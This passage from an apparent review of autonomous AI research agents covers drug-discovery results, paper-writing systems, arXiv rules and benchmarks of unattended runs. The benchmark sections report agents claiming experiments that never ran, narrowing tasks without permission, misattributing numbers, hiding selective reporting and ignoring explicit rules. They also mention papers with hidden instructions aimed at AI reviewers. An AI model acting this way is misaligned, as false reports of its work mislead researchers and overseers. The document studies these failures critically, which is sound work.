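If this is correct, it rules out the two most obvious ways for the Copenhagen work to have reached the agents. It doesn't answer Mestre's point about human guidance. An employee could have heard about the idea at a conference, or known which kinds of sequences were worth searching, without seeing a transcript. Two groups could also have found the same pattern independently, as often happens in science, especially if they searched similar databases.

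The best way to settle the matter would be to publish the original instructions, every later message from a person, and the agents' logs. Readers could then see when the pattern first appeared and whether anyone had pointed the agents towards it. They could also use the logs to see how much of the search a person had planned, which would matter even if nobody disputed who was first.

### From a promising result to an approved drug

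All the successes with Robin, Co-Scientist and the protein binders came early in drug development. Experiments have shown only that a binder sticks to a protein and that ripasudil makes cells in a dish swallow more beads. The table lists the main steps that usually remain, and its third column gives tasks that agents could plausibly speed up. For most of these steps, nobody has yet shown how much time agents would save.

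| Step | What it has to show | Where agents could save time | What they can't hurry much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further cell and tissue tests | The effect holds at several doses and in realistic tissue | Planning tests, analysing data | Growing and treating cells |
| Development of the medicine | The drug is stable, reaches the right tissue and is practical to manufacture | Suggesting changes, checking purity | Making and testing each version |
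| Animal studies | The drug helps at a dose that does little harm | Predicting side effects, designing studies | Watching for slow or delayed effects |
| Phase 1 trial | A small group of people can take it safely | Drafting plans, analysing results | Raising the dose in careful stages |
| Phase 2 trial | It shows signs of working in patients | Finding eligible patients | Recruiting and following them |
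| Phase 3 trial | It works in a large group, and the benefits outweigh the harms | Preparing and checking data | Waiting for the disease to change |
| Approval | A regulator accepts the evidence | Assembling the application | The regulator's review |

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's public guide to drug development, phase 1 usually takes several months, phase 2 up to two years and phase 3 one to four years. The agency then takes six to ten months to review a complete application. Together, these steps can take more than seven years, not counting animal studies or gaps between trials.

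Robin's developers estimate that their system cut the thinking work in one cycle of discovery from 872–937 human hours to less than two. At 174 working hours a month, this saves about five months of one person's time. If the estimate is right, a small laboratory could examine many more diseases, but the saving would not shorten a seven-year path through trials because it comes before the trials start.

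Agents can also save time later in the process. In a separate test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's check of a chemical sample. Claude returned its analyses within 23 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory had delivered its report four days after the first measurement, although its staff spent most of that time on other work. Anthropic says that much of the work of speeding up drug development depends more on policy and operations than on scientific ability.

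Ripasudil has already passed safety tests as a glaucoma eye drop, so researchers may need fewer new ones. But such a drop mainly has to act at the front of the eye, and the retinal pigment cells are at the back. Researchers would still have to show that enough ripasudil reaches those cells, because the cells in Robin's test received a high dose directly. Dry macular degeneration also progresses slowly, so a trial would need to follow patients long enough to see whether the drug preserved their sight.

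Gottweis and colleagues say Co-Scientist isn't designed to fully account for how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, or how drugs interact, or to produce a complete plan for a clinical trial. It also has little access to failed experiments, because scientists rarely publish them. An experienced researcher may know that a class of drugs has failed repeatedly, but the system relies mostly on published successes.

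Agents would save the most by choosing better drug candidates. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so recognising the failures in advance would save far more than analysing data faster. To show that agents can do this, researchers would have to follow many agent-chosen candidates through trials and compare them with candidates that people chose without agents.

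## Writing and publishing papers without human edits

The main systems that write complete papers do AI research, where an experiment can take hours instead of years. When the experiments end, the system has a folder of code, logs, numbers and charts, which it must turn into a paper that a stranger could follow and check.

### From logs to a manuscript

A system first has to decide what its paper will claim. If it waits until it has all the results, it can pick whichever number looks good. According to *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), PaperClaw, from the University of Tokyo, writes down the main result it aims to show before running any experiment. This includes the dataset, the methods to beat, the measure of success and the target. Each smaller hypothesis also gets its own criteria for success, which the system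 may not loosen later.

PaperClaw stops experimenting when it judges that it has enough for a paper, then selects the best-supported hypotheses to write about. A reader might see three successes without learning how many similar ideas failed. Ye and colleagues used a language model to judge the finished papers, so it isn't clear what human experts would think of them.

The Fully Automated Research System (FARS), from the company Analemma, splits the writing between two agents. An analysis agent reads the plan, logs and results, and prepares a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments and files behind it. A writing agent then drafts the paper from the blueprint, one section at a time. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) separated the two jobs to keep the writing agent from adding new claims.

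The analysis agent also makes the figures. It runs scripts on the saved results to produce charts, so anyone with the files can reproduce them. An image generator draws the diagrams of the method, which are harder to check because they could show a connection that doesn't exist in the code. The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's paper generator, uses a vision model to check figures for missing legends, strange axes and captions that don't match.

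Even a fluent draft can misdescribe the work. ScientistTwo, the system from Google Cloud AI Research, has agents that check its papers against the code and the literature. When Nam and colleagues audited 50 papers produced without these agents, the description of the method didn't match the code in 11 of them, and 19 of the 1,840 references failed the check for invented citations. In one project, the code broke the rules of the task, which made its result worthless. With the checking agents on, the system discarded that project, and the same audit found no problems in the other 49 papers.

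The draft then goes through a simulated peer review. In ScientistTwo, a reviewing agent scores the draft from 1 to 10 and lists its weaknesses. Another agent plans and runs experiments to answer the criticisms, and a third rewrites the paper. This repeats until the score reaches 8 or the system uses up its allotted rounds.

The risk is that the system learns to write papers that score well with one particular reviewer. Nam and colleagues measured this with a second AI reviewer that the system never saw. The table gives the share of papers on 49 problems each reviewer would accept.

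| Draft | Reviewer inside the system | Separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| After one round | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| After two rounds | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round helped, since both reviewers accepted many more papers. After the second, the inside reviewer accepted still more, while the separate reviewer accepted two fewer. That small drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the second round improved the papers for a fresh reader.

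The last step is to release the paper. FARS posted every finished paper from its first public run on an open web page, and it saved the plans, code, logs and drafts to a public repository that it operated itself.

### The AI Scientist's workshop submission

Clune reports the best-known attempt to get an AI-written paper through human peer review, at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects work on the limits of deep learning, including failed ideas.

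The team gave The AI Scientist the workshop's theme but no code template. The system proposed ideas and discarded any that were too close to existing papers. To test an idea, it wrote several versions of the code and ran them in parallel, for up to an hour each. When a version crashed, the system recorded the error and could try to fix it. A model compared the results and charts from the working versions and chose the most promising versions to develop further. The system repeated experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results varied, and removed parts of the method to test which ones mattered.

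It then combined the charts, filled in a conference template and searched the literature for citations in 20 rounds, writing a reason for each paper it chose to cite. The process usually took from several hours to a little over 15 hours.

People filtered the outputs at every stage and picked three finished manuscripts to submit, based on whether the idea suited the workshop, the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and the formatting was right. They didn't edit the papers or change the experiments. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI but not which ones.

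One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a negative result for a training method meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it. The team had decided in advance to withdraw any accepted paper because researchers had not yet agreed on standards for publishing fully automated work. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

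The workshop was fairly easy to get into, accepting about 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's own researchers thought one paper was good enough for the workshop and none was good enough for the main conference. They also found weaknesses in the accepted paper, including an unclear description of the method, inaccurate captions and a possible overlap between datasets. Because people had already removed the weaker papers, one acceptance in three doesn't mean that a third of the system's papers would pass.

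Clune calls this the first fully AI-generated paper to pass standard scientific peer review. But according to Scientific American, the Autoscience Institute says its system had papers accepted at ICLR workshops earlier, and the company Intology says its system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference. People checked Zochi's results before submission and dealt with the reviewers.

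The AI Scientist also has an automated reviewer, which combines five AI reviews into one decision. On papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. Human reviewers scored the same in a 2021 experiment in which two committees judged the same papers at another conference. But the AI reviewer would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected, while the equivalent figure for human reviewers was 17%. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences. Still, a system that relied on this reviewer to decide what to publish would release many papers that a conference would reject.

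### FARS and its 166 papers

Nobody chose the best papers from FARS. Analemma gave it nine topics in AI, such as continual learning and memory in agents, and let it run without human intervention. Its four stages work as follows:

- *Ideation.* A lead agent reads papers and public code, then writes a proposal built around one hypothesis. One agent tries to eliminate weak ideas early, and another accepts the proposal or sends it back. After repeated failures, the system takes the best draft it has, so it can't revise forever.
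- *Planning.* An agent turns the proposal into an ordered list of tasks, from installing software to running the final analysis. Tang and colleagues added this stage because models tend to rush through long projects and declare them finished too early.
- *Experiment.* The harness hands over one task at a time, and a separate agent checks that the work still matches the proposal. After the main experiments, the system decides whether the evidence justifies further analysis.
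- *Writing.* The analysis and writing agents produce the paper, and the system checks its numbers against the original files.

The 166 papers took about two and a half hours each, at an average cost of $1,120. More than half of them (94) were on topics outside the original nine.

Analemma recruited volunteer reviewers, 55 of whom wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. They used ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, on which 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The average rating was 3.17, and about half of the ratings were 0 or 2. No paper received a rating above 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, including 14 of the 45 with only one review and 2 of the 95 with at least two.

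A good FARS paper therefore costs much more than $1,120. If 16 in 140 papers reach the threshold, each success costs about $9,800. At the stricter figure of 2 in 95, each costs about $53,000. Someone also has to identify which papers are good.

The papers were weaker in contribution, meaning how much they add to what people know, than in presentation. On a scale from 1 to 4, reviewers gave them an average of 2.00 for contribution and 2.46 for presentation. Contribution also correlated more strongly with the overall rating (0.74, compared with 0.45 for presentation), so better ideas would probably raise the ratings more than a better writing agent would.

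Reviewers could see the code and logs, and had to check for integrity problems such as invented citations, unverifiable results and methods that didn't match the code. They reported at least one such problem in 39 of the 140 papers (28%), mostly the lowest-rated ones.

These reviews are better evidence than an AI judge's scores, but Tang and colleagues warn against treating them as an independent conference review. The volunteers picked which papers to review, and they used a language model for about three quarters of the reviews, mostly for summaries and polishing. Reviewers were also given instructions that favoured FARS. They were not to mark papers down for being short, and they were to treat a hypothesis that failed a rigorous test as a full contribution, so prejudice against negative results can't explain the low scores.

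FARS follows the same rule when it decides what to write. A failed hypothesis can become a paper as long as the experiment clearly tested it and the paper states its limits. This could save other researchers from repeating the failures. But a negative result from an agent is hard to interpret, because the idea may be wrong or the agent may have implemented it badly. Readers need the code and logs to tell the difference, which is a good reason to publish them with the paper.

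### ScientistTwo and the published methods

ScientistTwo starts from a problem in a paper that a leading conference has accepted. It lists the weaknesses of the published method and proposes fixes. To save computing time, it tries each idea on part of the data first and discards the ones that do badly. It then develops the best ideas, tests which parts of the most successful one matter, and writes a paper.

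The system beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. In one case, the system improved on the human method by 10.9%. Nam and colleagues then had it start from its own new method, and it improved on that by 9.6% and on the result by another 8.2%.

ScientistTwo attempted 38 problems from the NeurIPS conference and succeeded on 33. A run took two to three days and cost an average of $3,765 across 33 problems, so this average may leave out the failed runs.

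Nine experienced human reviewers then compared the 33 papers from those problems with accepted papers written by people. On a scale where 3 meant equal quality, ScientistTwo scored 3.0 overall. Reviewers preferred its choice of benchmarks and comparisons (3.5) and rated its methods slightly lower than the human ones (2.9). This result is impressive, but it covers only papers from successful runs, so it doesn't show what someone could expect from every run.

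The strongest human papers still did better than ScientistTwo's. The separate AI reviewer would have accepted 97% of the 64 papers in the test that the ICML conference had chosen to highlight, compared with 69% of the papers that ScientistTwo wrote on the same set of problems. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't consistently reach the level of the highlighted papers.

The team that built ScientistTwo also evaluated it, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no public release that would let others repeat the evaluation. The paper also points out that the tasks came with datasets and automatic scores. These made the work much easier, because someone had already found a worthwhile problem and worked out how to measure progress on it, and the system could measure within hours whether an idea had helped.

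ScientistTwo may write much better papers than FARS, but the two are hard to compare. ScientistTwo spent more than three times as much on each paper, the reviewers were different people, and FARS had to come up with its own hypotheses.

### Conferences and journals for agents

In October 2025, Stanford researchers and colleagues held Agents4Science, an online conference that required the main author of each paper to be an AI but allowed human co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the other 253, human experts read the 79 with the best scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

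The AI reviewers disagreed widely. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. On the papers that a person also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.9 points and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only the good results. The organisers detected and rejected two other submissions that contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers.

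References were a common weakness. An automated search found a match for every reference in only 44% of the submissions. A missing match doesn't prove that a reference is fake, but some authors also complained that their models had invented many.

Papers with more human involvement were accepted more often. AI had reportedly done at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23.3% of submissions, but for only 14.9% of accepted papers. About 12% of the papers in this group were accepted, compared with 19% of all submissions. The gap is suggestive at best, because authors estimated AI's share of the work themselves and only about seven papers in the group were accepted.

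Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the papers, found them technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. She warned that technical skill can hide poor scientific judgment. The FARS reviewers had a similar complaint and praised novelty less often than any other main strength.

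Agents also have permanent outlets, such as MoltJournal and ClawInstitute, where they can publish without competing for space in human journals. Readers of these outlets know that the papers come from agents. The value of each paper depends on who or what has checked it.

### Authorship and disclosure rules in late 2026

Most journals and conferences don't accept AI systems as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, explains that a chatbot can't take responsibility for whether the work is accurate and original. Authors may use AI but have to disclose it. ICLR's rules for its 2026 conference also required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for everything in the paper. Disclosure depends heavily on honesty, because journals and conferences usually have no reliable way to detect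 AI-written work, as Scientific American notes.

These rules allow a person to use an agent for most of the research. For example, Ha worked with The Agentic Scientist to produce a paper on a method for training neural networks, and the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted it as a talk. People checked the work thoroughly, edited the manuscript and took responsibility for its claims.

arXiv's rules matter most to paper-writing systems because it is the largest server for preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Authors must report any significant use of AI and can't list a language model as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. Volunteer moderators check submissions for basic standards but don't peer-review them.

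arXiv has added several restrictions since late 2025, as Gault (2026) recounts for the news site 404 Media.

| When | New rule |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review first |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one; an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit AI output they clearly haven't checked face a one-year ban |
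| October 2026 | Each author can make two new submissions a month and have three active at a time |

The first of these rules may have targeted the wrong papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) used two detection methods and found that AI-written text was more common in review articles than in other papers. But other papers are so much more numerous that almost six times as many of them were AI-written. The rule could also remove half of the papers on computers and society, a field that publishes many reviews.

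The ban applies when a paper contains clear evidence that its authors didn't check the AI's output. The Decoder cites invented references and leftover comments from the model, such as "Here is a 200-word summary", as examples. After the ban, an author's papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them. Specialists in research integrity welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The policy would also miss a system that writes clean papers with real references but wrong results.

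The monthly limit has a more direct effect on unattended systems. At two papers a month, one author would need almost seven years to submit the papers that FARS wrote in 17 days. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

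Submissions rose again in October, the first month of the new limit, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the limit, but a limit on each author can't do much about growth that comes from many people submitting one or two papers each.

### Should a system release papers that nobody has read?

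One argument for publishing without human edits is that people distort the record when they choose what to publish. Readers can learn little about The AI Scientist's typical output from the three papers its team chose to submit. People can estimate how often FARS succeeds only because it released everything it finished, including the weak papers. Human selection also tends to remove negative results.

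Another reason to publish without human edits is speed. Avasthi (2026), a biologist who wrote her essay with help from Claude, objects that under arXiv's limit, how much science enters the record depends on how much time human moderators have. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight can now answer in days a question that used to take months. If the results are sound, holding them for human review delays everyone who could build on them. Human review also isn't especially reliable. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the papers.

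Releasing an unread paper passes the work of reading it on to other people. The FARS reviewers needed about three weeks to cover 140 papers that the system had written in less than 17 days, and they never got to the other 26. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small share of authors who submit many poor papers take up so much of the moderators' time that good papers can wait days or weeks. At a larger scale, this becomes a problem for supervising all such systems.

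Unread papers can also mislead other agents, which may cite a well-formatted paper's conclusion without checking the code. A reader who finds a mistake in a human-written paper can write to an author who understands the work and has a reputation to protect. If nobody has read a paper, nobody can defend it, and its mistakes are unlikely to be corrected.

Both sides have a point, and the answer depends on where the paper appears. A clearly labelled public page with all the code and logs does little harm and lets researchers fully assess what the system can do. But on a general archive, readers assume that the named authors vouch for the work. Analemma made roughly this distinction. It released all 166 papers on its own page but sent only a small selection to arXiv, after people had checked the facts, the citations and the match with the underlying files. They also made sure each paper disclosed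 its AI origin, but did not change the ideas, experiments or results.

For medical research, that check should come before any public release. A bad machine-learning paper mostly wastes researchers' time, but a patient who reads that an approved drug might treat their disease could ask a doctor for it or buy it online long before anyone notices that the agent misread a trial.

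## How unattended runs go wrong

An agent that misreads one clinical trial can spoil a whole report on a disease, and a long run has hundreds of steps where it could make a similar mistake. Even a low error rate matters in an unattended run because nobody corrects the mistakes.

### How small errors add up

Suppose every step has a 99% chance of being right, and the result is right only if every step is. If the errors are *independent*, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability

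*P = 0.99ⁿ*

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, and any error makes the run fail, its chance of success is about 90% over 10 steps, 37% over 100 and less than 1% over 500. To succeed 90% of the time over 100 steps, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Experts judged 79.4% of the statements they checked in Kosmos's reports to be accurate. If errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on five such statements all being true would hold about 32% of the time (0.794⁵).

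These figures assume that errors are independent, which is a poor assumption, and real runs can do better or worse. They do better when the agent catches and fixes a mistake, as it often can when a program crashes, or when the failed step doesn't matter, such as one search out of twenty. Errors also tend to occur together. If the five Kosmos statements all rest on the same analysis, they will probably all be right or all be wrong, and the conclusion could hold nearly 79% of the time.

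*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that one agent's output becomes another's input, so an unchecked error can spread to later agents. An agent that gets 99% of steps right when it starts from correct information may do much worse when it starts from another agent's mistake.

Having a second agent check every step can also help less than expected if both agents use the same model. The checker may miss exactly the mistakes that the model tends to make, so the success rate of a 100-step run with a 1% error rate per step could stay close to 37%. If the checker instead missed one error in ten at random, the error rate would fall to 0.1% per step, and the run would succeed about 90% of the time.

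The formula shows why small error rates matter, but it can't predict how often a real run will fail. Measuring that requires giving agents real research problems and examining what they produce.

### Fifteen problems and 135 papers

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Most of the scientists were current or former staff of US national laboratories. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups, and an agent could do all of them with code alone. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results become useless.

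Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and a list of grading questions for each problem, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition their own paper had to meet. They could use the internet and had no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the harness restarted it up to five times with an instruction to review its work.

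Nine agents, each with a different model, wrote one paper per problem. The 135 papers took about 14 hours each on average. A judge model then checked three conditions:

- *Integrity.* The paper describes the work honestly. For example, its numbers match the logs and its method matches the code.
- *Completeness.* The agent has supplied everything the instructions required, including records of its experiments.
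- *Sufficiency.* The research meets the standard that the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

No paper met all three. Only 21 passed on integrity, one was complete, and none met the scientist's standard.

Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. Many had more than one problem. Crude cheating was rare, and only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the agent had computed them.

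The results varied widely between models. The last column of the table covers the questions about completeness and sufficiency.

| Model | Papers that passed on integrity | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
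| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 of 15 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The choice of model seems to affect a paper's honesty much more than the length of the run does. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the benchmark's data and found that papers that passed on integrity took a median of 2.3 hours, while those that failed took 9.2. But the link between run length and integrity disappeared once they adjusted for the agent and the problem. GPT-6 Astra was both the fastest agent and the most honest, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was the slowest and failed on integrity every time. Run length may matter less because a longer run gives an agent more time to repair mistakes as well as more chances to make them.

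### What the agents did wrong

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out why the papers failed. They chose the runs at random from an earlier set of 105 papers, so the rates may not hold for all 135. Three kinds of behaviour recurred, often in the same run.

The most common problem, found in 58 of the 64 runs, was lenient self-checking. The agent tested something narrow and treated the result as proof that the whole task was complete. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and this program took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan. It reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, although four planned experiments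 had never started. The agent kept relying on this checker in later reviews.

In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but didn't go back to fix it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to develop a method for predicting the energies of groups of atoms from less data than an existing method needed. After substantial attempts, it acknowledged that its method had missed the target and did worse than the existing one on all three additional materials. It then wrote a paper based on those results. The paper disclosed these shortcomings, and a human researcher might have done the same after months of work. Lee and colleagues object to the agent stopping, because it had no deadline and could have tried another approach.

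In 21 runs, the agent narrowed the task without permission. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 had to test a quantum simulation method on four problems, using two arrangements of the computer's qubits. For the two problems that needed the most computation, it skipped one arrangement, arguing in its log that an existing run would have given the same answer. In its final check, it looked only at the arrangement it hadn't skipped, and then reported that it had run all eight combinations.

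The logs also show agents repairing real mistakes. In one run, the agent noticed that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features its paper described, and added the rest. It's hard to say how much the three behaviours contributed to the failures, because every paper failed at least one condition, leaving no successful runs for comparison.

A smaller study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found similar behaviour. Agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished conference submissions, and the submissions' authors judged the resulting papers and rejected both. The agents dropped their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When criticised, they added caveats to their existing findings. They also ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length.

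### Is the benchmark too harsh?

A result of zero out of 135 partly reflects the grading, because a paper fails a condition if it fails a single question. There were about 18 integrity questions per paper. If GPT-5.6 Sol's failures had been spread randomly across them, its 88.7% pass rate would mean that only 12% of its papers, or about two out of 15, passed every question. Six did, because its failures were concentrated in the other nine.

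Lee and colleagues also tried a more lenient rule, which requires a paper to pass only 90% of the questions for a condition. Under this rule, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed on integrity, as did nine each from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents still had no papers that passed, so the strict rule can't explain their failures.

The strict rule matters more for completeness. The judge found that 128 papers had missing or inadequate files, such as a timestamped plan from before the experiments. Few journals would reject a paper for that alone. The 83 papers that missed the scientific targets are a more serious problem.

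One of Claude Opus 4.8's runs shows how hard it can be to separate a technicality from a real failure. The task called for ten runs of each method with different random seeds. The agent ran the simplest method only once, which was sensible because that method involves no randomness and would have given the same answer every time. But the agent then recorded that every method had ten runs, which was false.

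The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also a contestant and came first. To test for bias, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. The two models agreed on integrity for 22 of the 30, but Claude passed 12 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed only six.

| Company that made the agents' models | Integrity questions failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity questions failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
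|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Others (open-weight models) | 27.6% | 23.9% |

OpenAI's agents came first under both judges, so GPT-6 Astra probably did not win just because it preferred its own work. Claude was the more lenient judge for all three groups, especially Anthropic's agents, though that extra leniency could be due to chance. Nobody has established which judge was right when they disagreed, so the figure of 114 failures depends on the judge. Even so, Claude failed 18 of the 30 papers in a sample that deliberately included some that had passed.

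As another check, the scientists read three anonymous AI-written papers for each original paper. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its goal. On scientific quality and impact, the verdicts matched only 64% of the comments that the judge's questions covered. The scientists did not have to compare the papers with the logs, so the agreement supports the verdicts on sufficiency more than those on integrity.

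The benchmark also lacks a human comparison, because nobody had carried out these follow-ups before and there were no human papers to grade in the same way. Many published papers might fail too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Human papers rarely come with every log and file, so reviewers can seldom look for the kinds of mistakes the judge found here.

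The benchmark doesn't cover the newest models, and scores can change quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the integrity questions, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 90.4%. The table is therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often the latest ones fail.

### Why other evaluations look better

Human reviewers rated ScientistTwo's papers about equal to accepted conference papers, which seems hard to reconcile with zero out of 135. One reason for the gap is that ScientistTwo's problems came with automatic scores, while about half of the problems in *Into the Unknown* have no single score to improve, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question. ScientistTwo also checks its papers against the code, and the reviewers saw only papers from its successful runs.

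*A Living Benchmark for AI Agents in Science* supports this explanation. Its test, SciAgentArena, has about 200 tasks from several sciences and checks the agents' work step by step. Agents did well at data analysis when the task and criteria were clear, but they struggled to produce new insights and to keep exploring on their own.

The evaluations also differ in what the graders look at. A reviewer who reads only the finished paper can judge whether the idea is good and the argument makes sense, but can't see that four of the experiments never ran. The same paper could therefore impress the reviewers in one evaluation and fail an integrity check in another.

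### Real numbers in the wrong place

In the 114 failures, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that agents misreported their work more often than they invented results. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the text matched the code, but only 1% of those about numbers typed into the code as if they were results. Typical errors were small, such as a paper that reported ten repeats when the agent had run nine, or 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320.

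They then traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results, and the rest were settings or extraction errors. The agents' files supported 158 of the 211 results. Of the other 53, 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six didn't appear in the files at all. After a correction for how the sample was chosen, misattributed numbers made up about 81% of the unsupported ones.

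| What the paper reported | What the number was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| The error of the new method | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| The accuracy of the new method | The accuracy of the method it was competing with |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| A 1.57-fold increase in the number of quantum operations | The time taken by one step, 1.57 seconds |
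| An experimental result of 0.1000 | A setting in a configuration file |

These mistakes are easy to miss because the number looks right and anyone who searches the files will find it. They could also change a paper's conclusion, most obviously when the paper credits the new method with its competitor's result.

The 81% figure may overstate how often agents copied the wrong number by mistake, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the numbers in the papers, about 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. So a number that an agent made up would usually look like a misattribution. The match between 1.57 seconds and a 1.57-fold increase, for example, could easily be a coincidence. The study is good evidence that a large share of the unsupported numbers are misattributed, since several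 of them match a closely related result, but it can't show how many the agents invented.

Agents can also mislead readers with accurate numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents barely mentioned this selection or left it out, although their logs show that they were aware of it. Without the selection, most of the improvement they claimed disappeared.

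### Failures between agents

Each paper in *Into the Unknown* came from a single main agent. Systems with several agents can fail in all the same ways, and also in the exchanges between agents.

The best-known classification of these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, from 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, it sorts 1,642 logs from seven systems into 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The groups are poor design, such as a vague description of an agent's job; misunderstandings between agents; and failures to check the result. In the run on disease X, the lead agent might write a vague brief for the trial search, the safety agent might ignore a warning from the agent that studied past trials, or nobody might check the final ranking.

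MAST describes systems that ran on older models, so its counts are weak evidence of how often agents fail in late 2026. Its groups are still useful, and later work has refined them. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports a classification of failures that can occur when one agent passes work to another. The message can omit data, corrupt it, or use a term that the receiving agent interprets differently, and the receiving agent may lack the ability to do the task.

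*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the MAST taxonomy to agents that keep their information private from one another. MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace, so some of its failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own. Other problems become more likely, such as a task's scope changing as it passes from one agent to the next.

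Several studies suggest that groups of agents often fail because they don't correct a mistake that one agent has already noticed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents in a debate could receive a correction or new evidence and still keep their original answer. In one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the group instead lost a minority agent's better answer after the other agents criticised it. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

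These failures are hard to diagnose afterwards. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message and that judge models disagree about the cause. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people separately examined 536 failed runs. All three picked the same point of failure in 74% of cases but agreed on the full description of what went wrong in only 39%.

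### How cheating spreads

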